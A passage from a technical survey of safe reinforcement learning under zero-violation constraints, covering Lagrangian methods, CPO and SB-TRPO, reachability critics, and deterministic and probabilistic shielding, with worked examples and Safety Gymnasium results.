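| DDPG | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| TD3 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

The gain is large for PPO and TRPO, although the PPO figures vary by about 20 percentage points between runs. It is slight for DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored past experience. Zhang and colleagues claim to reduce violations by up to 74%. That figure matches the best single setting in a sensitivity test with PPO, where the violation rate was 20.4%, compared with 79.3% for PID. In the main comparison, which also covers a box-pushing task, violations were about 3% to 42% lower than with PID.

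Zhang and colleagues also examined trained policies on a swimming robot. ADRC lowered the violation rate from 28.0% to 14.2% with PPO and from 37.9% to 12.2% with TRPO. The average cost was below the limit of 25 in all four cases. They analyze only the average cost and do not claim that individual episodes are safe.

### When the limit is zero

Everything so far relies on the multiplier being able to both rise and fall. But with $d = 0$ and non-negative costs, the update in step 3 adds $\alpha \hat J_c$, which is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall.

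This works rather well in the two-route example. With $\alpha = 60$, the multiplier rises by 6 per round and passes 40 on the seventh update. It stops at 42 because the robot has switched to the long route and has no more collisions. Any multiplier above 40 gives the correct policy, so the multiplier doesn't oscillate around a value where the two routes tie. On a small problem with an obvious hazard, a proponent could reasonably call the zero limit the easy case.

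This works poorly when hazards are rare. While the robot is still on the short route, each update adds $\alpha p$ on average, and the multiplier has to reach $4/p$. That takes about $4/(\alpha p^2)$ updates, during which the robot keeps driving the dangerous route. The number of updates is seven for $p = 0.1$ and roughly 67,000 for $p = 0.001$.

Exploration causes a different problem. A policy that gives every action some positive probability, as many learning algorithms require, never has an expected cost of exactly zero, so the multiplier keeps growing throughout training. In principle this does no harm once a violation-free policy is the best one, but in practice the objective is usually divided by $1+\lambda$, which leaves reward with a weight of 1/41 at $\lambda = 40$ and 1/4001 at $\lambda = 4000$. Costs from early episodes permanently raise the multiplier, and the agent may become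 too cautious to learn the task.

Some of the refinements let the multiplier fall. The proportional and derivative parts of a PID controller shrink when violations become rarer, although its integral part only accumulates. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues lowers the multiplier a little at every step. With a limit of zero, if each update removes a fraction $\alpha\mu$ of the multiplier and adds $\alpha J_c$, the two changes balance when $J_c = \mu\lambda$. The robot would then settle near $\lambda = 40$ and still have a small collision rate of about $40\mu$.

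The theorems of Paternain and colleagues, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also do not apply when the cost limit is zero. They all assume a strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit, and no policy can have a negative expected cost. In a finite MDP, linear-programming duality still supplies a finite multiplier whenever a violation-free policy exists. With continuous actions, there may be no such multiplier. Suppose a robot in a corridor chooses a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, earns a reward of $v$ and collides with probability $v^2$. Under a hard constraint it must stand still. For a multiplier $\lambda \ge 1/2$, the penalised reward $v - \lambda v^2$ is highest at $v = 1/(2\lambda)$, so the robot slows down as the penalty rises but keeps moving at every finite penalty.

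## The view that the objective must demand zero violations

Most of the theory behind Lagrangian methods stops applying when the cost limit is zero. Raising the limit slightly is a natural response, but Wagner and colleagues object that this changes the problem. If a single collision is a catastrophe, no positive limit is acceptable, and an algorithm given one will use that allowance.

### What a positive limit describes

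Researchers usually set the cost limit to 25 in Safety Gymnasium, the benchmark suite that succeeded Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 when it touches a hazard, so a policy that averages 25 such costs per episode counts as acceptable. The limit seems unlikely to reflect a judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

Wagner and colleagues report that the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress in training is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on a box-pushing task, and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. It also varies with the algorithm and the network. A positive limit is supposed to state the safety rule, but it therefore also acts as a training hyperparameter, and the best value for training has nothing to do with the rule.

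One argument for positive limits is that no physical robot has a collision probability of exactly zero. A designer who would accept one collision in a million trips should therefore explicitly set the limit at 0.000001. This argument doesn't justify a limit of 25. A learner would need millions of trips to distinguish a limit of one in a million from zero, so the two pose nearly the same practical problem, and the algorithms below are attempts to solve it.

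### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. A Lagrangian method lets the agent exceed its limit and waits for the multiplier to catch up, whereas CPO tries to keep every single update within the limit. It does so inside a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy that the next policy may not leave. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between two sets of action probabilities $p$ and $q$:

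$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree, and infinite if $q$ gives no probability to an action that $p$ sometimes takes. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the ideal CPO update solves

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta,$$

where $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ averages the divergence over the states that $\pi_k$ visits and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region.

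Nobody can compute $J$ and $J_c$ for every nearby policy without running it, so CPO replaces both with straight-line estimates. If $\Delta$ is the change in the network's parameters, and $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the gradients of return and cost, the problem becomes

$$\max_\Delta\; g_r\cdot\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + g_c\cdot\Delta \le d, \quad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\!\top} F\,\Delta \le \delta.$$

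The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each parameter change alters the action probabilities. The trust region is needed because the linear estimates are accurate only near the current policy.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies the cost limit. Suppose the robot in the two-route example takes the short route on 80% of its trips, and the trust region lets that share change by at most 10 percentage points per update. A cost limit of 0.05 requires the share to fall to 50%, which is more than one update can achieve. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers cost as far as the trust region allows. After three such steps the share is 50%, and CPO can optimize reward again.

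With a limit of zero, recovery lasts much longer, and in the ideal version with finitely many states and actions, it never ends. If the current policy has any chance of a violation, a policy with zero cost must give probability zero to some action that the current policy takes, which makes the KL divergence infinite. No trust region of any size then contains a feasible policy, so the updates never take reward into account. The linearised version doesn't capture this infinite divergence and can occasionally leave recovery.

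Permanent recovery does no harm in the two-route example, because the robot can reduce its collision risk only by taking the long route, which is the right choice under a zero limit. It becomes a problem when an agent can lower its cost either by avoiding a place or by behaving safely there.

### How recovery steps lock in a poor policy

Wagner and colleagues give a small deterministic MDP in which this happens. From the first state, action $a$ leads to a second state, where the agent earns a reward of 1, and action $b$ earns nothing. In the second state, action $a$ incurs a cost and action $b$ does not. The agent could be a robot that chooses whether to enter a kitchen, where it is useful, and then whether to touch the stove. The best policy always enters and never touches the stove, with no cost and a return of $\gamma$.

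Let $u$ be the probability of entering and $v$ the probability of touching the stove once inside. The expected cost is proportional to $uv$. A recovery step never raises $u$, because a higher $u$ would raise the cost and use up part of the trust region. The return therefore stays at or below $\gamma$ times the initial value of $u$, however long CPO trains.

In fact $u$ falls, and in this example we can work out how far. To shrink the product $uv$ as much as possible, the step must divide the trust region so that a little more of it would buy the same relative reduction in $u$ as in $v$. Ignoring discounting, this gives

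$$\frac{u-u'}{1-u'} = u\,\frac{v-v'}{1-v'},$$

where $u'$ and $v'$ are the new values. Rearranged, the equation shows that every recovery step leaves the quantity $\frac{u}{1-u}(1-v)$ unchanged. If the robot starts with $u = v = 0.5$, that quantity is 0.5. As $v$ goes to zero, $u/(1-u)$ must approach 0.5, so $u$ settles at one third. The robot ends up leaving the stove alone almost always, and it still stays out of the kitchen on two runs out of three.

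### SB-TRPO: asking for a fraction of the reduction

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), the method that Wagner and colleagues propose, relaxes the demand on each step and keeps the zero limit as the destination. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region achieves. The update is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi) \le \delta.$$

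The safety bias $\beta$ is the fraction of the largest achievable cost reduction that the step must achieve. Some policy always meets this requirement, so the method needs no separate recovery step. Setting $\beta = 1$ reproduces CPO with its recovery steps. A smaller $\beta$ leaves part of the trust region free for improving reward.

In the kitchen example, if the first step again starts at $u = v = 0.5$ and the trust region allows a cost reduction of at most about 0.03, a full recovery step moves $u$ to 0.48 and $v$ to 0.46. With $\beta = 0.75$, the step has to reduce cost by only 0.0225. The step that does this with the most reward raises $u$ to 0.504 and lowers $v$ to 0.451, so nearly all of the change now goes into leaving the stove alone.

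The main theorem covers this ideal update in finite MDPs. From any starting policy, for $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and the return converges to the best return among policies with that cost. For $\beta = 1$, only the cost result holds. Roughly, the proof is by contradiction. If the policies settled near one that earns less than the best minimum-cost policy, mixing in a little of that better policy would meet the fractional demand and earn more, so the next update would move away.

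The theorem describes only the limit and gives no rate of convergence. Because every update keeps the KL divergence finite, it never removes an action that the agent currently takes. If the first policy can cause a violation, so can every later one. The probability of a violation shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the hard constraint is still unmet after any finite number of updates. The theorem also assumes that the agent solves each update exactly, which isn't possible with a neural network and sampled data.

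The practical algorithm separately computes the best step for reward, $\Delta_r$, and the best step for cost, $\Delta_c$. It then moves along $(1-\mu)\Delta_r + \mu\Delta_c$, using the smallest $\mu$ that achieves the required cost reduction. A second theorem shows that, with exact gradients, a short enough move in this direction lowers the cost, and that it doesn't lower the return if the cost step alone would not lower it.

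The kitchen example does not meet that condition, because the pure cost step lowers $u$. With the practical rule, the first step lowers $u$ to 0.489 and $v$ to 0.466. If the robot continues in small steps, $u$ falls to about 0.42 and starts to rise only after $v$ has fallen to about 0.1. So the practical rule escapes the trap here, but neither theorem guarantees that it will.

### The Safety Gymnasium comparison

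Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. In five of them, a small wheeled or pivoting robot senses its surroundings by lidar and has to circle inside a boundary, push a box to a target, or drive to a goal. These five were set to the difficulty level with the most hazards. In the other two, a simulated hopper or swimmer must move forward without breaking a speed limit. The ten baselines included CPO, several Lagrangian methods and the PID controller, all from a public library and with the cost limit set to zero. The researchers trained each method for 20 million steps from each of five random seeds and used $\beta = 0.75$ for SB-TRPO throughout.

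They scored the policies by safety probability, which is the fraction of episodes with no violations, and by safe reward, which is the average return over all episodes, counting unsafe episodes as zero. The results on the two Goal tasks were as follows.

| Method | Point Goal: safety probability | Safe reward | Average cost | Car Goal: safety probability | Safe reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
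| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 1.3 | 42 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 54 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 0.09 | 17 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 16 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | 9.3 | 0.82 | −0.73 | 13 |

CPO is the safest of the four, but it scores worse on the task than a robot that stays still. Safety Gymnasium gives a continuous reward for moving towards the goal and deducts reward for moving away, so a robot that retreats from a cluttered area ends with a negative return. In the recorded videos, CPO's car stays out of the part of the arena that contains the hazards and the goal. On the circling task, it moves back and forth near the centre and gets a safe reward of 0.96, while SB-TRPO gets 7.5 at the same safety probability of 0.99.

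The kitchen example predicts this behaviour, and a direct measurement supports the explanation. On the circling task, most of CPO's updates were at 90 degrees or more to the direction of increasing reward, while most of SB-TRPO's were at 60 to 70 degrees. On the hopper, however, both methods reached a safety probability of 1.0, and CPO earned slightly more reward.

The average costs in the table are stronger evidence against positive limits than the argument about catastrophes is. SB-TRPO's Goal policies have an average cost of 18, which is below the customary limit of 25, so they would count as safe by the usual criterion. Yet about one episode in three contains a violation, and those episodes have an average cost of more than 50.

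No method is close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. SB-TRPO's safety probability is 0.79 and 0.71 on the two pushing tasks and about two thirds on the Goal tasks, and the baselines that are safer mostly have negative or negligible reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy gradient estimates and the sparse cost signal. A robot that passes a centimetre from a hazard incurs the same zero cost as one that passes a metre away, so the robot learns little from near-misses. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

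### What changed when baselines received a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues retrained four baselines with a limit of 15 violations to test whether the zero limit was unfair to methods designed for positive ones. On the swimmer, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001, and a Lagrangian method's fell from 0.67 to zero. A violation in that task is a single step above the speed limit, so a policy allowed 15 such steps can commit at least one in almost every episode.

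The results on the easier tasks only partly support their summary that the relaxed limit reduced safety without much gain in reward. On the circling task, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54, but its safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3. On Point Goal, the relaxed limit helped some baselines considerably. The safe reward of C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies, rose from −2.2 to 1.2, while its safety probability fell from 0.88 to 0.66. SB-TRPO's results were close, with a safe reward of 1.6 at a safety probability of 0.68, and the difference is within the spread between seeds.

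A well-chosen positive limit can therefore achieve much of what SB-TRPO does on that task. The same limit works very badly on the swimmer task, which supports the complaint that the limit is a parameter to be tuned. SB-TRPO also has a parameter to tune, $\beta$, but a single value worked reasonably well on all seven tasks.

### How much the benchmark can show

Both scores are somewhat questionable. A robot that commits a violation in every episode has a safe reward of zero, which is higher than CPO's −1.3. Wagner and colleagues also compare safe reward only among methods whose safety probability is at least 0.5, a lenient threshold for a study of rules that must never be broken.

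They tuned their method more than the baselines, choosing $\beta$ after a small search over values from 0.6 to 0.9 but leaving the baselines at the library's default settings apart from the cost limit. They describe the method as not overly sensitive to $\beta$, but in a version that estimates returns with a learned critic, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the safety probability on Car Goal from 0.40 to 0.62 and reduced safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3.

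The scores average only the last 50 training episodes of each run, or 250 episodes over five seeds, and even a perfect record over 250 episodes is compatible with a violation rate of about 1%. The policies also sample their actions from a Gaussian distribution during these episodes, so part of the measured risk may come from exploration noise that a designer would switch off at deployment. This noise may help explain why even the most cautious baselines score below 0.9 on the Goal tasks, when a robot that stood still would presumably touch nothing.

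The suite simulates robots on flat arenas with coloured obstacles. It is useful for comparing how well algorithms trade reward for safety under the same conditions, but it provides no evidence that any of them satisfies a hard constraint.

### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

CPO and SB-TRPO both constrain violations on average, over starting states and runs. Setting the limit to zero is equivalent to forbidding violations everywhere, but the learner still receives only one number for the whole task, which doesn't identify the dangerous states. Other researchers impose the constraint on each state separately.

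One way to do this uses the remaining budget $\eta$ from the first section, which turns negative once a run exceeds its allowance. In Saute RL (Sootla and colleagues, 2022), the agent observes $\eta$ along with the rest of its state, and a large penalty replaces the reward once $\eta$ is negative. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP with a Bellman equation, so any standard algorithm can work on it. The agent can also drive more carefully when little of the budget is left, which a policy that sees only its position can't do.

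The accounting is exact in every run, but the finite penalty used in training weakens the guarantee. The new problem is fully equivalent to the constrained one only when the penalty is infinite. With a budget of zero, $\eta$ only records whether a violation has happened. If a collision in the two-route example then carries a penalty of $n$, the robot avoids the short route only when $n$ exceeds $4/p$, the same threshold as for a fixed weight in the previous section.

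*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) lists Saute RL among the methods that enforce safety only on average. Saute RL's stated constraint is stronger, since it applies to each run with probability one. But the description does fit what a learner with a finite penalty actually optimises. How often the trained agent stays within its budget therefore has to be measured, as with the other deep learning methods.

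### One multiplier per state

A single Lagrange multiplier penalizes risk at the same rate everywhere. Suppose the robot serves two depots, each with a short and a long route as before, and the short routes have collision risks of 0.1 and 0.001. Each short route earns 4 more reward than the long one, so the multiplier must exceed 40 to keep the robot off the first short route and 4,000 to keep it off the second. A shared multiplier must therefore exceed 4,000, and then an error of 0.001 in the estimated risk of a perfectly safe route shifts its value by more than the difference in reward between the routes.

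The alternative is a separate multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for every state $x$. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to produce the multipliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why earlier attempts oscillated even more than the ordinary loop. When the network raises the penalty at a hazard, it also raises the penalty at nearby safe states. When the policy later stops visiting the hazard, the network can lose the high penalty it had learned there.

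Their method, ALaM, works with a feasibility function $F^\pi(x)$, for which they use the discounted number of violating steps that follow if the agent starts in $x$ and obeys $\pi$. The rule is $F^\pi(x) \le 0$ for every starting state. Since this $F^\pi$ is never negative, their policy objective simplifies to

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda(x)\,F^\pi(x) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,F^\pi(x)^2\Big].$$

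The squared term penalizes a violation immediately, even before the multiplier rises. ALaM updates the multipliers by computing the target $\max\big(0,\ \lambda(x) + \rho F^\pi(x)\big)$ for each sampled state and training the network to reproduce it. The coefficient $\rho$ grows by 1% whenever violations are too large for its current value, up to a maximum of 5.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that any policy the sequence settles near is safe and optimal. The proof relies on strong assumptions: the environment and policy are deterministic, the network represents every multiplier exactly, and the agent solves each policy problem completely. It also requires the return to be a concave function of the policy and $F^\pi(x)$ a convex one, conditions that do not generally hold in reinforcement learning. Paternain and colleagues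 got around the lack of concavity by using occupancy measures, but ALaM's designers say that extending this approach to infinitely many constraints is a serious difficulty, so they assume concavity instead.

The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists. The corridor robot problem from the previous section has none, even though the reward is concave in the robot's speed and the collision risk is convex in it.

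When $F^\pi(x)$ cannot be negative, the target for $\lambda(x)$ is never below its current value, so the per-state multipliers are only pushed upwards, as a single multiplier is at a limit of zero. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the rule to $F^\pi(x) \le 0.1$ to prevent over-cautious policies, which means the constraint is no longer hard. With their discount factor of 0.99, a starting state satisfies the relaxed rule even if one violating step is certain to follow 230 steps later. Training would still penalise states closer to the violation, because it samples states from all along past runs.

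The experiments covered eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with four million steps and five seeds. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost among eight methods, and its training curves were visibly steadier than those of the earlier multiplier network. Replacing the curve-fitting step with ordinary gradient ascent brought back more of the oscillation. But the reported costs are averages, and the overall comparison rescales them between the best and worst method on each task, so it ranks the methods without showing how many episodes were free of violations.

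The learned multipliers indicate how dangerous each state is. Around an obstacle, they increase with the robot's speed because a faster robot takes longer to brake. Inside the obstacle, they decrease with speed because a faster robot leaves sooner and so accumulates fewer violating steps. By this measure, a fast collision with a person would count as less serious than a slow one.

### Learning the safe set by reachability

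Reachability methods avoid this by recording the worst moment of a run in place of a sum. The designer supplies a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state breaks the rule and at most zero otherwise, for instance the robot's speed minus the speed limit. The safety value of a state is

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t\ge0}\, h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

the worst value of $h$ that the most careful policy would still encounter. The safe set consists of the states with $V_h^*(s) \le 0$.

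Suppose a car is 5 metres from a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 6 metres per second it needs 3.6 metres to stop, so it is in the safe set. At 8 metres per second it needs 6.4 metres, so a collision is unavoidable, even though the car has touched nothing and its cost so far is zero. The safety value already reflects this danger, and because $h$ can measure distance, near-misses also provide information. In the navigation tasks where SB-TRPO failed, the cost signal neither reflected danger before a collision nor provided information about near-misses.

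If the environment is deterministic, the agent can learn these values from experience in much the same way as it learns rewards. With $s'$ the state that follows action $a$,

$$Q_h^*(s,a) = \max\big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h^*(s',a')\big\}.$$

This equation holds because the worst moment from now on is either the current one or a later one. An action is acceptable in $s$ when $Q_h^*(s,a) \le 0$, and an agent that starts in the safe set and takes only acceptable actions stays in that set. In practice, the agent trains a neural network, called the safety critic, on a slightly discounted version of the equation.

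In Safe Score Matching, the method of Li and colleagues, the policy pursues reward in states that the critic classifies as safe, using only actions that the critic accepts. In all other states, it ignores reward and tries to minimize the worst future violation. Unlike in CPO's recovery step, the agent can still pursue reward in safe states when the policy has a nonzero risk of violations elsewhere.

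The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps, five in this case. It can make passing an obstacle on either side more probable than the path between them that hits it, which a policy with a single peak of probability cannot do. In a test with a simulated drone, the trained policy passed the obstacles on either side from almost the same starting point.

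The theorems in *Safe Score Matching* describe the action probabilities that the policy should aim for if the critics are given and correct. They don't show that training finds such critics. If the safety critic's error is at most $\varepsilon$ wherever the agent consults it, then any unsafe state that it classifies as safe has a true value of at most $\varepsilon$. Requiring a margin of $\varepsilon$ would exclude those states too. The experiments used no margin, and Li and colleagues note that it is generally hard to know when such an error bound holds. Their analysis also leaves out random outcomes, such as the collisions on the short route.

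The measured results are mostly good. On two speed-limit tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with one million steps and five seeds, the method averaged 0.5 violating steps per episode for the swimmer and 0.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, for a simulated running animal. A diffusion policy trained against an average-cost budget of 25 averaged 6.5 and 42.0 violating steps on the same tasks. On three flight-control tasks, the method had the best or nearly the best task performance. However, when a drone had to follow a circle close to its altitude limits, RESPO, a rival reachability method, judged more starting states safe and was more often right about them.

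Demanding safety in every state was not enough to prevent violations. RAC, an older reachability method with a simpler policy, aims to satisfy the same kind of constraint, but it averaged 392 violating steps per episode on the running task because two of its five training runs broke the speed limit at almost every step. The reliability of the critic seems to matter more than the strictness of the objective.

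The critic's conservatism can also worsen task performance. To judge whether a state is safe, Safe Score Matching tries several actions near the policy's proposed action and takes the lowest predicted violation. On one drone task, judging each state by a single action gave no violations in 500 test episodes, but the final tracking error was almost three times that of the default, which tries eight. Li and colleagues used a Goal task only for two side studies of the method's settings and the choice of policy network. They did not compare Safe Score Matching with other methods on that task, so its advantage is still untested on sparse hazards, where SB-TRPO and CPO fall short.

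## The view that unsafe actions should be blocked: shielding

Reachability methods learn the safe set from experience, so the agent's safety depends on how accurate its critic is. In shielding, the designer instead uses a model to compute which states are safe before training begins. A separate component, the shield, then blocks or replaces every action that could take the agent out of those states. The shield works the same way whether the learner is a lookup table or a large network, and regardless of what it has learned. For advocates, the main attraction is that the safety rule can therefore hold from the first step of training.

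### From a written rule to a safe set

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the idea from formal verification and adapted it to learning agents. Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after every switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level because this is not known beforehand.

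The designer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, in which $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The requirement that a valve which has just closed must stay closed becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big).$$

The method covers rules whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps, such as "never overflow." It does not cover "eventually reach the goal," because the agent might still reach the goal later, no matter how many steps have passed.

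A standard procedure turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads each step's events and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule. Here the automaton has to track how long the valve has kept its setting, which can't be inferred from the water level alone.

The designer also supplies a safety abstraction, which for the tank describes only how the level can change. It must include every change in level that the real tank can produce, and it may include others. It needs no probabilities and no description of the heater. The amount of computation needed to build a shield therefore depends on the size of the rule and the abstraction, not on how complicated the rest of the environment is.

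Automaton and abstraction together define a game. The environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. The tank's game has 602 states. Solving it means finding the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. Let $W_0$ contain every state except the error state, and repeat

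$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible successors in } W_k \,\}$$

until nothing changes. Every round but the last removes at least one state, so a finite game always comes to an end. What remains is the safe set $W$. In each state of $W$, the shield permits exactly those actions whose possible successors all lie in $W$.

For the tank, the resulting shield enforces two thresholds that do not appear in the rule. It blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so from 94 litres the tank could fill up. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level has reached 4 litres, because after the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

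### Why checking one step ahead is not enough

Suppose a car on a circuit reaches state B, just before a bend. The action "fast" leads to state C, where the car is in the bend at high speed, and "slow" leads to state D, where it is in the bend at low speed. In C the driver can brake or steer, and either action may lead to a crash or to D. From D the car continues around the circuit back to B.

A shield that checks only whether the next step can cause a crash permits "fast" in B, because the move to C can't cause one. But every action available in C may cause a crash, so the shield then has no safe action to permit.

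Computing the safe set starts from $W_0 = \{B, C, D\}$. The first round removes C, because neither braking nor steering is certain to keep the car within the set. B remains because of "slow", and D remains because it leads to B. The second round changes nothing, so $W = \{B, D\}$, and the shield forbids "fast" in B. If the car had no "slow" option, the second round would remove B and the third would remove D, leaving the set empty. The designer would then know that no policy can satisfy the rule on this circuit.

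The computation depends only on which transitions are possible, so its result is the same whether the crash probability in C is one half or one in a billion.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved two properties of such a shield. First, it always leaves an action available, because every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action and that action leads back into $W$. Second, it interferes as little as the abstraction allows. For each blocked action, some environment consistent with the abstraction exists in which taking that action risks a violation that no later behaviour could rule out. If the designer knew only that the tank's inflow was below 10 litres per second, the shield would have to keep the valve shut at levels that are in fact safe.

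### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. To the learner, this is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with some actions removed. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the learning algorithm must then accept an action mask, which not every implementation does.

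A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and substitutes another action if the choice is unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm and can be added to a trained policy without retraining. The designer can make the substitute a fixed fallback, such as braking, or the safe action with the highest estimated value. Alshiekh and colleagues have the agent rank actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the shield can also project the choice onto the nearest safe action, as Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*.

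When a shield corrects an action, the learner has to credit the reward to either the action the agent chose or the one it actually took. In the two-route example, suppose a post-shield replaces every "short" with "long". The robot chooses "short", takes the long route and earns 6. If the learner credits that reward to "short", both choices look equally good, and the robot may go on choosing "short" indefinitely. This does no harm while the shield is on, but if someone switches it off, one in ten trips by the short route ends in a collision. If the learner instead records a punishment for "short", the robot comes to prefer the long route without ever having had a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues caution that even punishment doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. A pre-shield has to stay on too, because the agent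 learns nothing about actions it was never allowed to choose.

### Thresholds on risk

A shield of this kind imposes a hard constraint. In the two-route example, it blocks the short route, so the robot earns 6 per trip. If the long route carried any risk, the shield would permit no action. Most physical environments resemble this case, and probabilistic shields are meant to handle them.

They rely on a graded version of the safe set. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever violating the rule that any policy can achieve from $s$. The risk of an action is

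$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_{\min}(s'),$$

the probability of a violation if the agent takes $a$ now and behaves as safely as possible ever after. Pranger and Könighofer's shields permit an action when its risk is at most a fixed threshold. The version that Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced in 2020 compares each action with the safest one available. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, it permits an action when $\delta \cdot \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If the long route has a risk of one in a million and $\delta = 0.1$, the robot may take any action with a risk of up to ten in a million. If the long route has no risk at all, the shield permits only risk-free actions, whatever positive $\delta$ the designer picks.

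Small risks accumulate under any such threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.001, and at each of 1,000 steps the agent takes an action with an independent 0.001 chance of a violation, although a risk-free alternative exists. The shield permits every one of these actions because it calculates each action's risk as if the agent will take the safest available actions afterwards, which this agent never does. The probability of at least one violation is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

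A designer who knows the length of a run can set the shield's threshold by dividing the acceptable total risk by the number of steps. For a total of 0.05 over 1,000 steps, the threshold would be 0.00005. By Boole's inequality, the risk over the whole run then stays within 0.05, provided some action always meets the threshold. But the shield would also block an action with a risk of 0.01 that the agent needs only once per run, even though that risk is well below the acceptable total.

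Heck and colleagues proved that changing the threshold cannot always solve the problem, because sometimes no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a fatal action and a harmless one, and the rule allows a violation probability of at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. A shield that leaves every safe policy alone must permit the fatal action in each room, so it also permits the disastrous policy. The shield observes only the room the agent is in, while the rule limits the total probability of violation across both rooms. This conflict disappears when the acceptable probability is zero, and the original shield then achieves both aims.

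They propose several less ambitious shields. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as the original shields. An optimistic shield assumes the best, and it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. The most useful compromise starts with a cautious shield and adds permissions one at a time, either from a log of past decisions or during operation, as long as the total stays within the limit. These shields were guaranteed safe and considerably more permissive than the alternatives, but building one can require a very large number of logged decisions.

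### Carrying a violation budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the accumulation problem by adding a violation budget to the state. The method applies to finite MDPs in which the designer knows the safety-relevant transition probabilities. It guarantees that the violation probability stays below a chosen $p$ throughout training and afterwards, without the linear programs that earlier methods with strict guarantees relied on.

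Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to uncertain probabilities and spell out how the budget moves from step to step. For known probabilities, the rule is as follows. The run starts with a budget $y = p$. At each step the agent chooses an action together with a budget $v(s')$ for every state that might come next. No state may receive less than $\beta(s')$, an upper bound on its lowest achievable risk, which is 1 if the rule has already been broken there. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget is no larger than the current one:

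$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s')\Big] \le y,$$

where the average runs over the agent's own random choice of action and budgets.

This is enough for the guarantee to hold. The expected budget never rises, so it is still at most $p$ after any number of steps. The budget equals 1 in every run that has broken the rule, so the share of such runs can't exceed $p$.

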